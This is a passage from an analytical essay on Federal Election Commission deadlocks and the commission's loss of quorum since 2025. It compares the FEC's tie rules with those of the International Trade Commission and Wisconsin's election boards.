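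The abrupt timing suggests that the new commissioners were the main immediate cause of the deadlocks, and disputes over the First Amendment gave them more to disagree about. This weakens the critics' first premise but does not refute it. The commission's structure allowed three appointees to make deadlock common, though it did not do so by itself. Three appointees who wanted more enforcement would not have had the same power.

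*Reforming The FEC*, by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, supported a new structure but called good appointments the simplest fix. It argued that any president could nominate commissioners of any party who believe in the agency's mission. Presidents have usually deferred to congressional leaders instead, so this fix requires a president to break a custom that helps members of Congress in both parties.

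### Whom the blocs protect

Many people assume that commissioners deadlock because each side protects its own party. To test this, it helps to distinguish partisan blocs, which vote according to who is accused, from ideological blocs, which vote according to the kind of accusation.

| The accused | If the blocs are partisan | If the blocs are ideological |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | Democrats vote to investigate, Republicans vote no | Democrats vote to investigate, Republicans vote no |
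| Democrat | Republicans vote to investigate, Democrats vote no | Democrats vote to investigate, Republicans vote no |

Cases against Republicans therefore cannot show which kind of bloc is voting, since both theories predict the same votes. In the case about Trump's $130,000 payment to Stormy Daniels before the 2016 election, two Democrats voted to proceed, two Republicans voted against, and the case ended. That split looks like party loyalty, and Weintraub wrote in another case that her Republican colleagues' priority seemed to be dismissing anything related to Trump.

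In several cases against Democrats, commissioners voted against their own side's interests. Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign faced a complaint that it had illegally coordinated with Correct the Record, a political committee that supported her. Two commissioners on the Democratic side voted to investigate and two Republicans voted against, so the case failed 2–2, just as the Trump case did. Potter and Ravel list two similar splits, one over help that Clinton's campaign allegedly received from a super PAC and the other over a law firm accused of disguising the source of donations to Democratic candidates. In both, the Democrats voted to pursue the case and the Republicans voted to dismiss it.

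Potter and Ravel chose these cases to make a point, so Weintraub's broader claim matters more. She wrote in 2022 that whenever the commissioners had split over the General Counsel's recommendation to find reason to believe, the Republicans had opposed enforcement and the Democrats and the independent had supported it. The commissioners' certified votes become public once a case closes, so her opponents could have refuted this with a single counterexample. Instead, Smith and David Keating, the president of his institute, described much the same pattern in the Washington Examiner. They wrote that it was not uncommon for three Republicans to let a Democrat off while the Democratic commissioners voted for further action.

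One case in Ravel's 2017 report is better evidence of compromise than of either kind of bloc. According to the main text, a Hawaii union accused of forcing employees to campaign for a Democratic congressional candidate escaped because the commissioners deadlocked and "did nothing". But according to an endnote, they eventually voted 6–0 to find no reason to believe the coercion charges, and agreed to pursue the union for failing to report its spending properly.

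The votes are also better evidence about Republicans than about Democrats. One of the complaints about limited liability companies accused the musician Pras Michel of hiding a donation to a super PAC that supported President Obama's reelection. A single Republican vote would have started an investigation, but no Republican voted for one, so they passed up a real chance to pursue a supporter of the other party. The Democrats who voted yes may have been just as willing to investigate their own side if their votes had decided the outcome, but their votes are weak evidence of this because they could expect the motion to fail.

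The party-line statistics from NBC News and Foley would look the same whether the blocs were partisan or ideological, because they don't account for who was accused.

A rule that ignores party can still help one party more than the other. Most of the nonprofit groups in Ravel's examples supported Republicans, so a narrow reading of the registration rules helped Republicans more in those elections, even if the commissioners would have applied it to any group. That advantage may shift, since Smith's list of the largest groups that spent money in 2018 without disclosing all their donors includes Planned Parenthood and Everytown for Gun Safety as well as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

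The evidence therefore goes against the idea that commissioners deadlock to shield their own party. Potter and Ravel accept this, writing that Republican commissioners mostly refuse to enforce the law "against anybody, Democrat or Republican". Ravel had agreed with an interviewer on The Diane Rehm Show (2015) that the dispute was really over the agency's mission.

McGahn, Hunter and Petersen defended the commission in 2013 by arguing that Congress had not designed an agency that one party could use "as a partisan weapon", according to IVN's *FEC Commissioners Defend Agency Performance* (2013). But in the splits that Weintraub describes, the Republicans were blocking cases that Democrats wanted to bring against people of both parties, which doesn't look like stopping a partisan prosecution. The defenders' best answer is that commissioners don't attempt partisan prosecutions because the four-vote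 rule would defeat them. The record can't show whether that is true.

### What goes unenforced

Cooksey (2023) told a House committee that commissioners had reached bipartisan agreement in 90% of the enforcement cases they had recently closed. Even Ravel voted with the Republicans on 20 of 25 enforcement matters in her first year, she told WNYC Studios.

Failed votes can also be part of reaching a settlement. In a case involving the company American Pacific International Capital, Petersen and Hunter counted 13 motions, more than half of which failed. The commissioners then approved agreements under which the accused paid nearly $1 million. A count that treats every case with at least one deadlock as an agency failure would include this one.

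The critics' complaint is stronger for a few kinds of cases that determine how money flows in large campaigns. Potter and Ravel wrote in 2021 that the FEC had never fined a super PAC for coordinating with a candidate. Weintraub complained that the Republican commissioners had turned down every coordination case before them.

The commissioners deadlock partly because they disagree about how much proof they need before they investigate. Ravel argued that "reason to believe" should be a low threshold, well below the standard for winning a civil lawsuit, because its purpose is to let the staff find out what happened. She accused the Republicans of raising the threshold without a majority to do so. Petersen and Hunter believed that investigating political activity itself burdens free speech and needs a solid basis. Both positions are reasonable in general, but coordination usually happens in private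 conversations, so a commissioner who wants good evidence of it before issuing a subpoena will seldom see any.

The Murray Energy case shows how a tie at this stage can keep the FEC from checking disputed facts. A complaint alleged that the coal company and its chief executive had pressed employees to give to Republican candidates, including Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential race. News reports quoted employees who had been made to feel that "if you don't contribute, your job's at stake". According to an internal memo to staff, the company had been "insulted" by every salaried employee who did not support its efforts. The General Counsel recommended an investigation, but the commissioners split 3–3, even though the main dispute was over facts that an investigation could have checked.

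Other disputes are mostly about the law, and deadlock in those cases is harder to call non-enforcement, because if the commissioners who vote no have read the statute correctly, there was no violation to punish. Robert Bauer, a Democratic campaign lawyer with 27 years of practice before the agency, told a Senate committee that much of the criticism ignored "legitimate, good faith differences" over the statute. The courts have supported each side at times. In September 2016 a federal district court ruled that the Republican commissioners had acted contrary to law in dismissing complaints against two conservative groups, and that part of their reasoning "blinks reality". Earlier that year the D.C. Circuit had upheld a narrow donor disclosure rule and written that the FEC has a special role in protecting the First Amendment.

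Ending a deadlock doesn't necessarily produce enforcement. Fischer, a critic quoted in The Daily Beast, said the arrival of another Democratic commissioner seemed to have led to "less enforcement, not more". If one Democrat often joins three Republicans, those cases end by majority vote. Smith says critics dislike losing and would be no happier to lose 3–2.

Commissioners enforce much of campaign finance law, including rules that both parties accept. They have largely not enforced it in the three contested areas where the most money is at stake: coordination with super PACs, registration by politically active nonprofits, and disclosure of those groups' donors.

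### Smith's dilemma

Potter and Ravel endorsed a five-member commission with no more than two members from any party, so that three votes could decide a case and no party could supply all three. Smith argues that any odd number would be worse than six, whatever one assumes about the commissioners.

If commissioners are experts who judge each case on the evidence and the law, he argues, then not proceeding when three favor a case and three oppose it is hardly a failure of the agency. If they are politicians who vote for their party's interests, an odd number of commissioners would let the party with the extra seat use campaign finance law to punish the other, and ties prevent this. He therefore considers an even split better in either case. He also notes that critics cite this safeguard when it suits them. When Republicans accused the FEC of partisan investigations, Democracy 21 answered that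 none of them could have gone forward without a Republican's vote.

Smith compared the FEC with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has five members and regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Under Tom Wheeler, a Democratic chairman, the FCC split 3–2 along party lines on 26% of major orders. Smith wrote that if the FEC found people liable in 26% of its cases by party-line votes, campaign finance regulation would face "a true crisis of democratic legitimacy". A 2007 study by Daniel Ho, which *Partisan Balance With Bite* cites, supports part of this picture. It found that party affiliation strongly predicted FCC members' votes, whichever party's president had appointed them.

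Smith used the FCC's 26% figure mainly to show that the FEC's deadlock rate is not unusual, but the comparison is loose. The FCC figure covers only major orders, while the FEC rates he compared it with included fines for late reports and cases decided without a meeting. On the other hand, commissioners often hold several votes on one FEC case, so a rate based on any failed vote exaggerates disagreement. The closest match is probably the share of debated cases that ended in nothing but deadlock, which was about 16% from 2012 to early 2019. By that measure, FEC commissioners disagreed less often than FCC commissioners, although the FEC cases that ended in agreement include many dismissals.

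The comparison is less useful for judging abuse, because an FCC majority that outvotes the minority on telecommunications policy is not prosecuting that minority. Smith's prediction depends on commissioners using their votes against the other party, but the voting record since 2008 suggests that they follow their own views of the law, a possibility his dilemma omits. If commissioners have firm and opposing views on regulation, rather than being neutral experts or party agents, a fifth seat would give power to one view of the law. The majority would apply that view to both parties, and the prevailing view would change when the presidency did.

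An odd number of commissioners might be an improvement, but it could also let a deregulatory majority repeal existing rules. The Brennan Center notes that commissioners who oppose stronger rules can block enforcement on an evenly divided FEC but cannot repeal rules they consider outdated. Smith accused Weintraub of using the even split to preserve old regulations after *Citizens United*, by refusing to repeal the outdated ban unless her colleagues accepted new disclosure rules. On a five-member commission, she might have lost a 3–2 vote years earlier.

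Critics also reply to Smith that a low overall rate of deadlock is irrelevant because deadlocks fall on the most important cases. Ravel wrote that commissioners had deadlocked or fallen short in nearly every major case of the previous several years. Smith answered an earlier version of this claim by looking at Democracy 21's examples from the decade before 2002. There were only eight, and one was a decision not to file a brief in a Missouri case. He suspected that critics call a case important simply because it deadlocked.

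Smith's point about 2002 is good, but it is weak evidence about the years since, when some cases were large. Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit, spent $39.1 million over nineteen months in 2010 and 2011, and the General Counsel recommended investigating whether it should have registered. Smith also concedes that commissioners probably split more often on controversial questions, but argues that partisan abuse is most dangerous in those cases. This is a serious argument, but it means that the safeguard is strongest in the cases where critics say the law matters most.

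The other reply is that half the members have no right to decide for the whole. Smith asks why a 3–3 vote that ends a case is worse than a 3–2 vote that ends it. In a 3–2 vote, a majority has made a decision, and the FEC can be held to its reasons later. A 3–3 vote leaves the outcome to the default rule, which in enforcement always favors the accused. Campaign lawyers then learn what three commissioners will tolerate and advise their clients accordingly. Ravel quotes a New York Times passage that calls the result a growing body of "unofficial law", which three commissioners wrote without having to persuade a fourth.

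Any default rule for tied votes has to favor someone, however, and there are good reasons to favor the person the government wants to penalize. Petersen and Hunter's principle that the tie goes to the speaker is most convincing when the vote is on a lawsuit or a penalty. It is less convincing at the first vote, which only decides whether to look into a complaint, yet the FEC requires four votes at both stages.

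### The safeguard and its limits

In 2025 Potter and Adav Noti, the Campaign Legal Center's executive director, argued against restoring the FEC's quorum because they preferred an inactive agency to one that Trump could use against his opponents. Smith and Keating accused them of hypocrisy, since Potter and Noti had both spent years asking for an odd number of seats. The charge has some merit, because anyone who wants a president to appoint a deciding vote should be willing to accept one appointed by a president they distrust.

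But Smith and Keating also asked where Trump would find a fourth vote to punish Democrats, since no more than three commissioners can be Republicans. Under the statute, he could appoint independents who agree with him if the Senate confirmed them. If the courts uphold Trump's claimed power to dismiss commissioners, a president could also create the vacancies. Protection against a partisan FEC therefore depends on custom as well as the number of seats. A five-member commission would have the same problem, because its fifth member would be only as independent as the president and Senate wanted.

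### What each side would have to show

Critics would need evidence that an odd-numbered commission enforces the law against its own majority's allies. The Democrats' votes to investigate Clinton don't provide it, because those votes were unlikely to succeed. State agencies might provide it. Ravel pointed out that California's five-member Fair Political Practices Commission imposed nearly $900,000 in fines in 2016, while the FEC, which covers the whole country, imposed about $595,000. But the two agencies enforce different laws, and total fines don't show who paid them. A useful comparison would record the party of the accused and of the majority in each case. Critics would also have to show that deadlocked complaints were often well founded, perhaps by examining cases in which later lawsuits or prosecutions revealed the facts.

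To show that the safeguard works, defenders would need at least one good example of commissioners from one party trying to pursue an opponent for something they had excused in an ally, and failing for lack of a fourth vote. If such cases are rare because the rule discourages them, partisan prosecutions should be more common at agencies where one party has a majority, which the same state records could be used to check. Defenders would also have to explain why the protection needs to apply before an investigation begins, since later votes and a court could still protect the accused from a penalty.

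## Tied votes and empty seats

Since May 1, 2025, the FEC has had too few commissioners to vote on enforcement, rules or legal advice, so it has neither deadlocked on these matters nor decided them.

A tied vote stops only a case on which the commissioners disagree, while the lack of a quorum stops every case, including those that six commissioners would have settled unanimously. In the twelve months before the quorum lapsed, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in civil penalties, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). From the lapse until October 2026, it resolved no cases and imposed no new penalties.

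A tie leaves a record of votes and reasons that a judge can sometimes review. Without a quorum, the commission produces no such record and cannot close files, so complaints stay confidential, and both the people who filed them and the people accused in them have to wait.

The four-vote requirement stays the same when seats are empty, so three vacancies stop the agency completely. A president can cause this by dismissing commissioners or nominating nobody, a Senate majority by never scheduling a hearing, a party leader by suggesting no names, and a commissioner by taking another job. None of them has to give a reason or disagree with anyone about campaign finance law. The vacancies block every case until someone fills a seat, without three commissioners having to vote together each time.

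### Four losses of quorum

Garrett counts four periods in which the FEC had fewer than four members.

| Period | Length | Why fewer than four remained | Members left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2008 | about six months | Temporary appointments expired while the Senate was still considering nominees | 2, one from each party |
| August 31, 2019–June 5, 2020 | about nine months | Petersen resigned, and two seats were already vacant | 3 |
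| July 3–December 2020 | more than five months | Hunter resigned | 3 |
| Since May 1, 2025 | 19 months by December 2026 | Trump dismissed Weintraub; Cooksey and Dickerson resigned | 3, then 2 from October 2025, both Democrats |

The present shutdown has already lasted about twice as long as the next longest, and nearly as long as the other three together. (Other counts differ by a week or two. The news site NOTUS, in *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), gives 266 days for the shutdown of 2019–20, because it starts from the announcement of Petersen's departure and stops just before the Senate confirmed his successor, who took office more than two weeks later.)

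Late in 2007, several commissioners' recess appointments were about to expire, which would leave only two members. A president makes these appointments without a Senate vote while the chamber is away. The commissioners amended a set of internal rules called Directive 10 to settle what such a small group could do. Fewer than four members may still meet, approve educational guides and other general information, appoint certain staff and handle basic administration. The law and existing regulations stay in force, and staff may continue work that the commissioners authorized earlier.

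The two commissioners who remained in 2008 were David Mason, a Republican, and Weintraub. They had no power to approve requests for advisory opinions, but they discussed them in public meetings to give campaigns some feedback during a presidential election year. Some lawyers objected that the two lacked the authority even to hold these discussions. Donald McGahn withdrew a client's request that January, and five months later the Senate confirmed him as a commissioner. Commissioners did not hold such discussions in the later shutdowns.

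The shutdown of 2019 took longer to develop. Ann Ravel left in February 2017 and Lee Goodman a year later, and neither was replaced. In September 2017 Trump nominated the Texas lawyer Trey Trainor, but for the seat that Petersen still occupied, so confirming him then would not have added a member. The White House submitted Trainor's name four times before the Senate Rules Committee held a hearing in March 2020, when the agency had been without a quorum for six months. The Senate confirmed him that May by 49 to 43. This restored the quorum for four weeks, until Hunter left. The agency then had no quorum again until December, when the Senate filled three seats at once.

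### The shutdown since May 2025

All six seats were full when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Cooksey resigned on January 20 to become counsel to Vice President JD Vance. In a letter dated January 31, Trump dismissed Weintraub, who was chair that year. She made the letter public on February 6, describing it as "purporting to remove me". A White House spokesperson said Trump had decided whom he wanted as chair and it wasn't Weintraub. But under FECA the commissioners, not the president, elect the chair. By February 7 the FEC's website listed her seat as vacant, and she took no part in the open meetings that resumed in late March.

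Her dismissal reduced the commission to four members, and it lost its quorum when Dickerson left on April 30. Trainor resigned on October 3. Since then the only commissioners have been two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, and for the first time one of the major parties has no member.

Weintraub's firing accounts for only the first five months of the shutdown. Had she stayed, the Commission would have had four members, enough for a quorum, from May until Trainor left in October 2025. After that it would have had only three even with her, so the three Republican resignations were enough to keep the agency closed as long as nobody filled the seats.

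Two members of the same party can do even less than Mason and Weintraub could. Under Directive 10, a motion needs a majority of the remaining members, and it fails if every vote for it comes from one party. With this clause, the commissioners of 2007 extended the idea behind the four-vote rule to the agency's routine business. Garrett observes that the clause appears to apply now for the first time. On its face, it prevents Broussard and Lindenbaum from approving even an educational guide when they agree.

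Trump nominated nobody for more than nine months after the quorum lapsed. In February 2026 he named two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, just enough to restore it. The Senate Rules Committee had held no hearing by early October, and the Senate had still not acted by November 6, three days after the midterm elections. A person familiar with the committee's work told NOTUS in the spring that there were "paperwork issues". The committee declined to comment on its timetable, and the White House would say only that the nominations existed, so it is unclear whether anyone wants the agency closed. Republicans controlled both the White House and the Senate throughout, so neither delay required disagreement between the parties.

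The shutdown has changed who takes which side in the argument about the FEC. Potter and Noti preferred an idle agency to one that Trump could use, while the strongest recent plea for restoring the quorum came from ten former Republican commissioners, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. They wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, that the even split prevents partisan control only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum. They thus conceded a point that the case for deadlock usually leaves out, which is that the split can make each party persuade the other only if both have commissioners serving. The signers included Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, whose departures had emptied the Republican seats.

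They also had a partisan reason to hurry. Democrats had just won the Senate, with at least 54 seats, and in January would gain the power Republicans had held to keep commission seats empty. The letter warned that the nominations could then stall "indefinitely" and leave Republicans in an untenable position for the 2028 campaign.

### Cases against the clock

FEC staff are still preparing cases that the commissioners can't decide. On the first anniversary of the shutdown, Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* that the agency's lawyers were still accepting complaints and recommending whether to find reason to believe. Other staff were reviewing financial reports, running training sessions and answering calls from committees. If Ruth Kessler had filed her complaint about Ohio Futures in the summer of 2025, it could have gone through all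 the staff's work and then stopped before the first vote. She could still have sued over the inaction, a remedy that former FEC staff member Tom Moore believes exists for moments like this one.

In early March 2026, Broussard put the number of pending enforcement matters at 195 or more. By October it was 307, about twice the 154 of a year earlier. At the pace of the last year with a quorum, a restored Commission would need about 20 months to close 307 cases, even if nobody filed another complaint. It would also have fewer staff. The agency had 250 in January 2026, the fewest since fiscal 1990, while the number of transactions that campaigns and committees reported to it grew more than elevenfold between 2012 and 2024.

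The five-year statute of limitations keeps running even when the commission lacks a quorum. By December 2026 it had ordinarily expired for conduct before December 2021, and during 2027 it will expire for most of the 2022 midterm campaign. The New York Times reported on December 2 that hundreds of people are subjects of pending cases, including the president, a former White House press secretary and the world's richest man, and that dozens of the cases will probably end in dismissal. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes the passage. NOTUS had warned in the spring that the time limit might keep the FEC from ever ruling on some complaints, and that complaints from 2025 and 2026 could plausibly wait until 2029 or later.

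A backlog can also affect cases after the quorum returns. The controlling commissioners cited it as one of their reasons in the Rick Scott case, and under the D.C. Circuit's current decisions, courts cannot review a dismissal when the commissioners give a reason of that kind. If the court leaves those decisions in place, the next commissioners will be able to cite the backlog, often truthfully, to drop cases without judicial review.

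The FEC has also stopped giving legal advice. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked in April 2026 whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted and attended hearings. An official replied the next day that the FEC could not issue advisory opinions until it had a quorum. Her question looks like the sort of practical request that the Commission kept answering in the years when it deadlocked on controversial requests. Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, got a similar reply when he asked about campaigns trading on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Two House members, one from each party, asked the FEC to help keep AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterms. Broussard answered that the agency "cannot proceed". She signed as an individual commissioner because she had no authority to speak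 for the FEC without a quorum.

Lawyers disagree about whether campaigns have become bolder. Noti told CBS News that a belief that anything goes had produced "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see". Bradley Smith told NOTUS that no decent attorney would advise a client to break the law because the FEC had no quorum. Neither offered figures. Smith's argument is good for recent conduct, because a violation committed in October 2026 can be punished until October 2031, when different commissioners may be in office, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges in the meantime. It is weaker for conduct that is already four years old, and for clients who expect that a full Commission would deadlock on their case anyway.

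### Removing members and finding votes

When Trump dismissed Weintraub, nobody knew whether the courts would let a president remove members of an independent agency at will. The courts have since decided that question for another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Its statute let a president remove any of its five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired its two Democrats in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

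The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and files lawsuits on the government's behalf. In his view all of this is executive power, so the people who exercise it must answer to the president, who can remove them at will. The decision overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on that precedent, and that the Constitution lets Congress limit the grounds for removal.

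The ruling does not directly settle the position of FEC commissioners. The majority declined to "determine the fate of officials not before us" and left room for exceptions for bodies with an unusual history, such as the Federal Reserve. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part. Unlike the FTC's statute, FECA has no removal clause for a court to strike down. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed this out in a footnote, adding that the FEC and similar agencies had generally been independent in practice despite lacking formal protection.

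Still, the reasoning favors the president. The FEC writes binding rules and sues violators, and Roberts supported his point about lawsuits by citing *Buckley*, the 1976 decision about the FEC itself. If those powers are executive, a removal clause in FECA would be invalid, so it hardly matters whether the law contains one. A commissioner's best remaining argument may come from another passage in *Buckley*, which Roberts also cited, suggesting that gathering and publishing information can be work for Congress. Much of what the FEC does fits that description. But the commissioners who oversee donation disclosure also vote on whether to sue, so the argument would have to account for that power too.

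Even if a court applied *Slaughter* to the FEC in full, the president would gain less there than at agencies with an odd number of seats. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has five seats. One party may hold three of them, and three members make a quorum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda* (2026), Trump fired two of its Democrats but kept the third, Kalpana Kotagal. The Republican majority needs her for a quorum, though she opposes it. Trump has now nominated another Republican, and Democratic senators expect him to dismiss Kotagal once the Senate confirms the nominee, since three Republicans could then act without her.

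Some senators fear the same sequence at the Federal Communications Commission, which has the same numbers. Boursorama's *Un sénateur républicain bloque la nomination d'une candidate de Trump* (2026), a French translation of a Reuters story, reports that Republican senator Thom Tillis blocked a nominee to that agency in December 2026 because the White House had not paired her with a Democrat.

Dismissing Democratic commissioners cannot give a Republican president the four votes the FEC needs to act, because Republicans can hold only three seats. Each dismissal removes a possible fourth vote. A president can block action alone by dismissing members until fewer than four remain, but to make the agency act he still needs a fourth vote from outside his party.

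The threat of dismissal could still change how a commissioner votes. Kotagal told the Associated Press that she is conscious every day that Trump could fire her, and an FEC commissioner might feel the same pressure. But firing one member of a four-member Commission would end the quorum and any chance of the four votes the president wanted. The threat would therefore be much more useful to a president who wanted to prevent a decision than to one who wanted a particular decision.

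The Election Assistance Commission, a federal body that helps states run elections, has a similar weakness. It has four seats, divided evenly between the parties, and needs three votes to act. It lost its commissioners in July 2026 and cannot make decisions until at least three new ones take office.

Confirming Stow and Woodson would restore the FEC's quorum with two Republicans and two Democrats. Any one of the four could then block a case, and if any one left, the FEC would lose its quorum again. Broussard's term expired in 2023 and Lindenbaum's expires in April 2027, though both may stay until their successors take office.

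## Other rules for breaking or avoiding a tie

A 3–3 vote stops an FEC investigation before it begins because of several independent choices Congress made. It gave the agency six seats, required four votes for action, and let a failed vote result in no action. It also made the staff wait for the commissioners before investigating and left review to the federal courts. Legislators who designed other agencies, or tried to redesign the FEC, kept some of these choices and changed others.

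| Body or proposal | Seats | Most seats for one party | Default outcome when the votes split evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEC | 6 | 3 | No action |
| International Trade Commission, on dumped or subsidized imports | 6 | 3 | Counts as a yes |
| International Trade Commission, on surges of imports | 6 | 3 | The president may adopt either side's finding |
| Wisconsin's former board of judges | 6 | No party seats | No action |
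| Wisconsin Elections Commission | 6 | 3 | No action |
| H.R. 1, a bill to restructure the FEC | 5 | 2 | No even split if all five vote yes or no |
| Freedom to Vote Act, a later bill | 6 | 3 | The staff's finding stands |

### The agency where a tie means yes

Smith found only two other federal agencies with an even number of commissioners, the Election Assistance Commission and the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC). The ITC is the closer match. Under the U.S. Code's *Organization of Commission* section, the president appoints its six members with the Senate's consent, and no party may hold more than three seats.

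One of the ITC's main jobs is to decide whether imports are harming American producers. The Commerce Department first determines whether a foreign company is "dumping" goods, or selling them in the United States for less than their fair value, and whether a foreign government is subsidizing them. The ITC then decides whether the imports are causing material injury to an American industry, threatening to cause it, or keeping a new industry from getting established. If both agencies answer yes, importers pay extra duties.

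When the six members of the U.S. International Trade Commission (ITC) divide evenly on whether imports have injured a domestic industry, the law treats the result as a finding of injury (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *Tie Votes at the ITC*, 2015). Three ITC members can therefore get duties imposed without persuading a fourth, while three FEC commissioners can only prevent action. The rule also covers the ITC's later reviews of existing duties, so a tie keeps them in force.

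Congress created the agency in 1916, as the Tariff Commission, after President Wilson asked for a body free of favoritism toward any party. Congress added the tie provision for dumping cases in 1958. According to the appeals court in *Border Brokerage Co. v. United States* (1981), the stated purpose was to strengthen deterrence and make enforcement more certain, faster and more efficient. Congress wrote a similar provision for subsidy cases in 1974 and carried both into a new law in 1979.

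*Border Brokerage* concerned steel reinforcing bars from Canada. The commissioners had split evenly on whether the imports injured an American industry, so the government imposed duties. A company sued, arguing that due process requires a majority. The judges answered that the Constitution itself departs from majority rule. Each state has two senators regardless of its population, and if a presidential election goes to the House, each state has one vote.

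The ITC's commissioners vote separately on each kind of injury, and a yes on any of them counts as a yes overall. In 1988 two commissioners found that brass from Japan and the Netherlands was injuring American producers, one found only a threat of injury, and three found neither. The ITC counted this as a 3–3 tie and so as a yes. A Dutch producer and an importer objected that a majority had rejected each kind of injury. In *Metallverken Nederland BV v. US* (1989), a judge of the U.S. Court of International Trade called their reading illogical. If two commissioners found present injury, two found a threat and two found that a new industry couldn't get started, all six would have found harm, yet under that reading the ITC would have to answer no. Siemens later made the same argument in an appeal over another 2–1–3 vote and lost (the opinion is on FindLaw).

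Congress set a different rule for ties in "safeguard" cases, which concern import surges whether or not anyone has traded unfairly. If the commissioners tie on whether a surge is causing serious injury, the president may treat either group's answer as the agency's. The court quoted this rule in *Corus Group v. International Trade Commission*. The commissioners may also agree on injury but split three to three over the remedy. If the president then adopts one group's remedy, the law treats the other group's as the ITC's official finding, which Congress can enact instead.

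That arrangement makes sense for safeguard cases because the president decides what to do about them anyway. At the FEC, it would let the president decide whether to investigate his own opponents.

The ITC can also start an investigation more easily than the FEC can. When the law lets the commissioners decide whether to investigate, half of those voting can open an investigation, and half can order a hearing. Three FEC commissioners who want to investigate a complaint can do neither.

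Vacancies do much less damage at the ITC too. A majority of the commissioners in office is a quorum, however few there are. In 2025 three commissioners, Amy Karpel, David Johanson and Jason Kearns, voted unanimously to keep duties on quartz surface products from India and Turkey, according to a USITC news release. In July 2026, the Senate confirmed five new commissioners, filling all six seats. International Trade Insights (2026), a trade law blog, reported that the Finance Committee had approved the five a day earlier with large bipartisan support. By then, the two FEC nominees had waited five months without a hearing. The party limit is the same at both agencies, so it cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that companies and unions in both parties' states want decisions from the ITC, while few members of Congress gain from an active FEC.

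### Whether the rule has worked

The agency often found no injury even though a tie counted as a yes. From 1954 to 1979, it conducted 223 dumping investigations under the old law, according to a history published by the USITC. It found injury in 45% of them, found none in 53%, and ended the rest without a decision. The tie rule applied for all but the first few of those years. The totals don't show how many of the injury findings came from ties, so they can't be used to measure how much difference the rule made.

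In July 2015 the ITC ruled that tires from China were injuring American producers. Inside U.S. Trade's *In Tie Vote, ITC Find U.S. Producers Are Injured By Chinese Tire Imports* reported that the vote was 3–3 along party lines and called it a victory for the United Steelworkers union. Daniel Ikenson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that favors free trade, complained that "tie votes go to the protectionists" and pointed out that opponents of the duties would have needed four votes to win (Ikenson 2015). FEC critics have the opposite complaint, that ties block enforcement.

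The vote on tires fits a wider pattern. Aquilante (2018), in *Undeflected Pressure*, studied every final ITC vote on dumping from 1989 to 2010. The votes depended heavily on which party had appointed the commissioner, and on whether the industry asking for protection was a large employer in the states of that party's leading senators. This pressure seemed to matter most when the evidence was unclear. Ties are probably most common in the same cases, so the ITC's rule may often let one party's response to pressure decide what the government does. Adopting the rule at the FEC could be riskier, because the political stakes for commissioners' sponsors are more direct there.

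Judges have also been almost twice as likely to send the ITC's injury findings back after an even split as after a unanimous vote. That comparison comes from *Judicial Review of ITC Material Injury Determinations* (2009), in which James Lyons, an ITC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, listed the 226 decisions between 1980 and July 2008 in which the Court of International Trade reviewed the agency's final injury findings. Judges sent back 38% of them overall. Close cases are harder to justify under any rule, so the difference doesn't show that the tied cases were decided wrongly. In the brass case, the judge sent the finding back because one commissioner might have mistaken a fact, and Lyons's next entry for the case records a 4–2 vote finding injury. A dispute over industrial belts likewise went from 3–3 to 5–1 after being sent back.

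An ITC tie produces a decision with reasons that judges can examine, and the commissioners have no prosecutorial discretion that would shield it from review, whereas someone who loses because of an FEC tie may get no review.

Indonesia challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO) after the ITC found that coated paper from Indonesia threatened American producers. WTO agreements require "special care" in cases that rest only on a threat, and Indonesia argued that a tie could not meet that standard. The United States replied, in USTR's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Second Panel Meeting* (2017), that "special care" concerns the analysis and that each country may choose its own voting procedure. It added that Indonesia's logic would also bar a single official from deciding alone, a practice Indonesia said it was not disputing. The WTO panel rejected the claim, Inside U.S. Trade reported.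 The panel's report came out on December 6, 2017, according to the WTO.

The American argument about a single official is a good defense of the rule's legality but a weaker defense of its fairness, because the rule favors the domestic industry in every tie. Congress accepted that bias openly when it passed the law to protect American manufacturers. To copy the rule at the FEC, Congress would have to decide that wrongly investigating a campaign does less harm than wrongly failing to investigate one.

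### Wisconsin's two boards

In 2007 Wisconsin's legislature created the Government Accountability Board to oversee elections, ethics and campaign finance. Like the FEC, it had six members and needed four votes to act, but no seat belonged to a party. The members were all former judges, whom the governor chose from candidates that a panel of sitting judges had screened. Daniel Tokaji, an election law scholar, recommended the board to other states in a 2013 article, *America's Top Model*.

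The board's staff helped prosecutors investigate whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with conservative groups during the recall elections of 2011 and 2012. In July 2015 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ended the investigation, holding that state law did not cover the alleged conduct. Republican legislators saw the investigation as proof that a board without party seats could still pursue one party. Defenders of the board saw its abolition as punishment for investigating the governor. Walker signed the law replacing the board in December 2015, and that timing fits both accounts.

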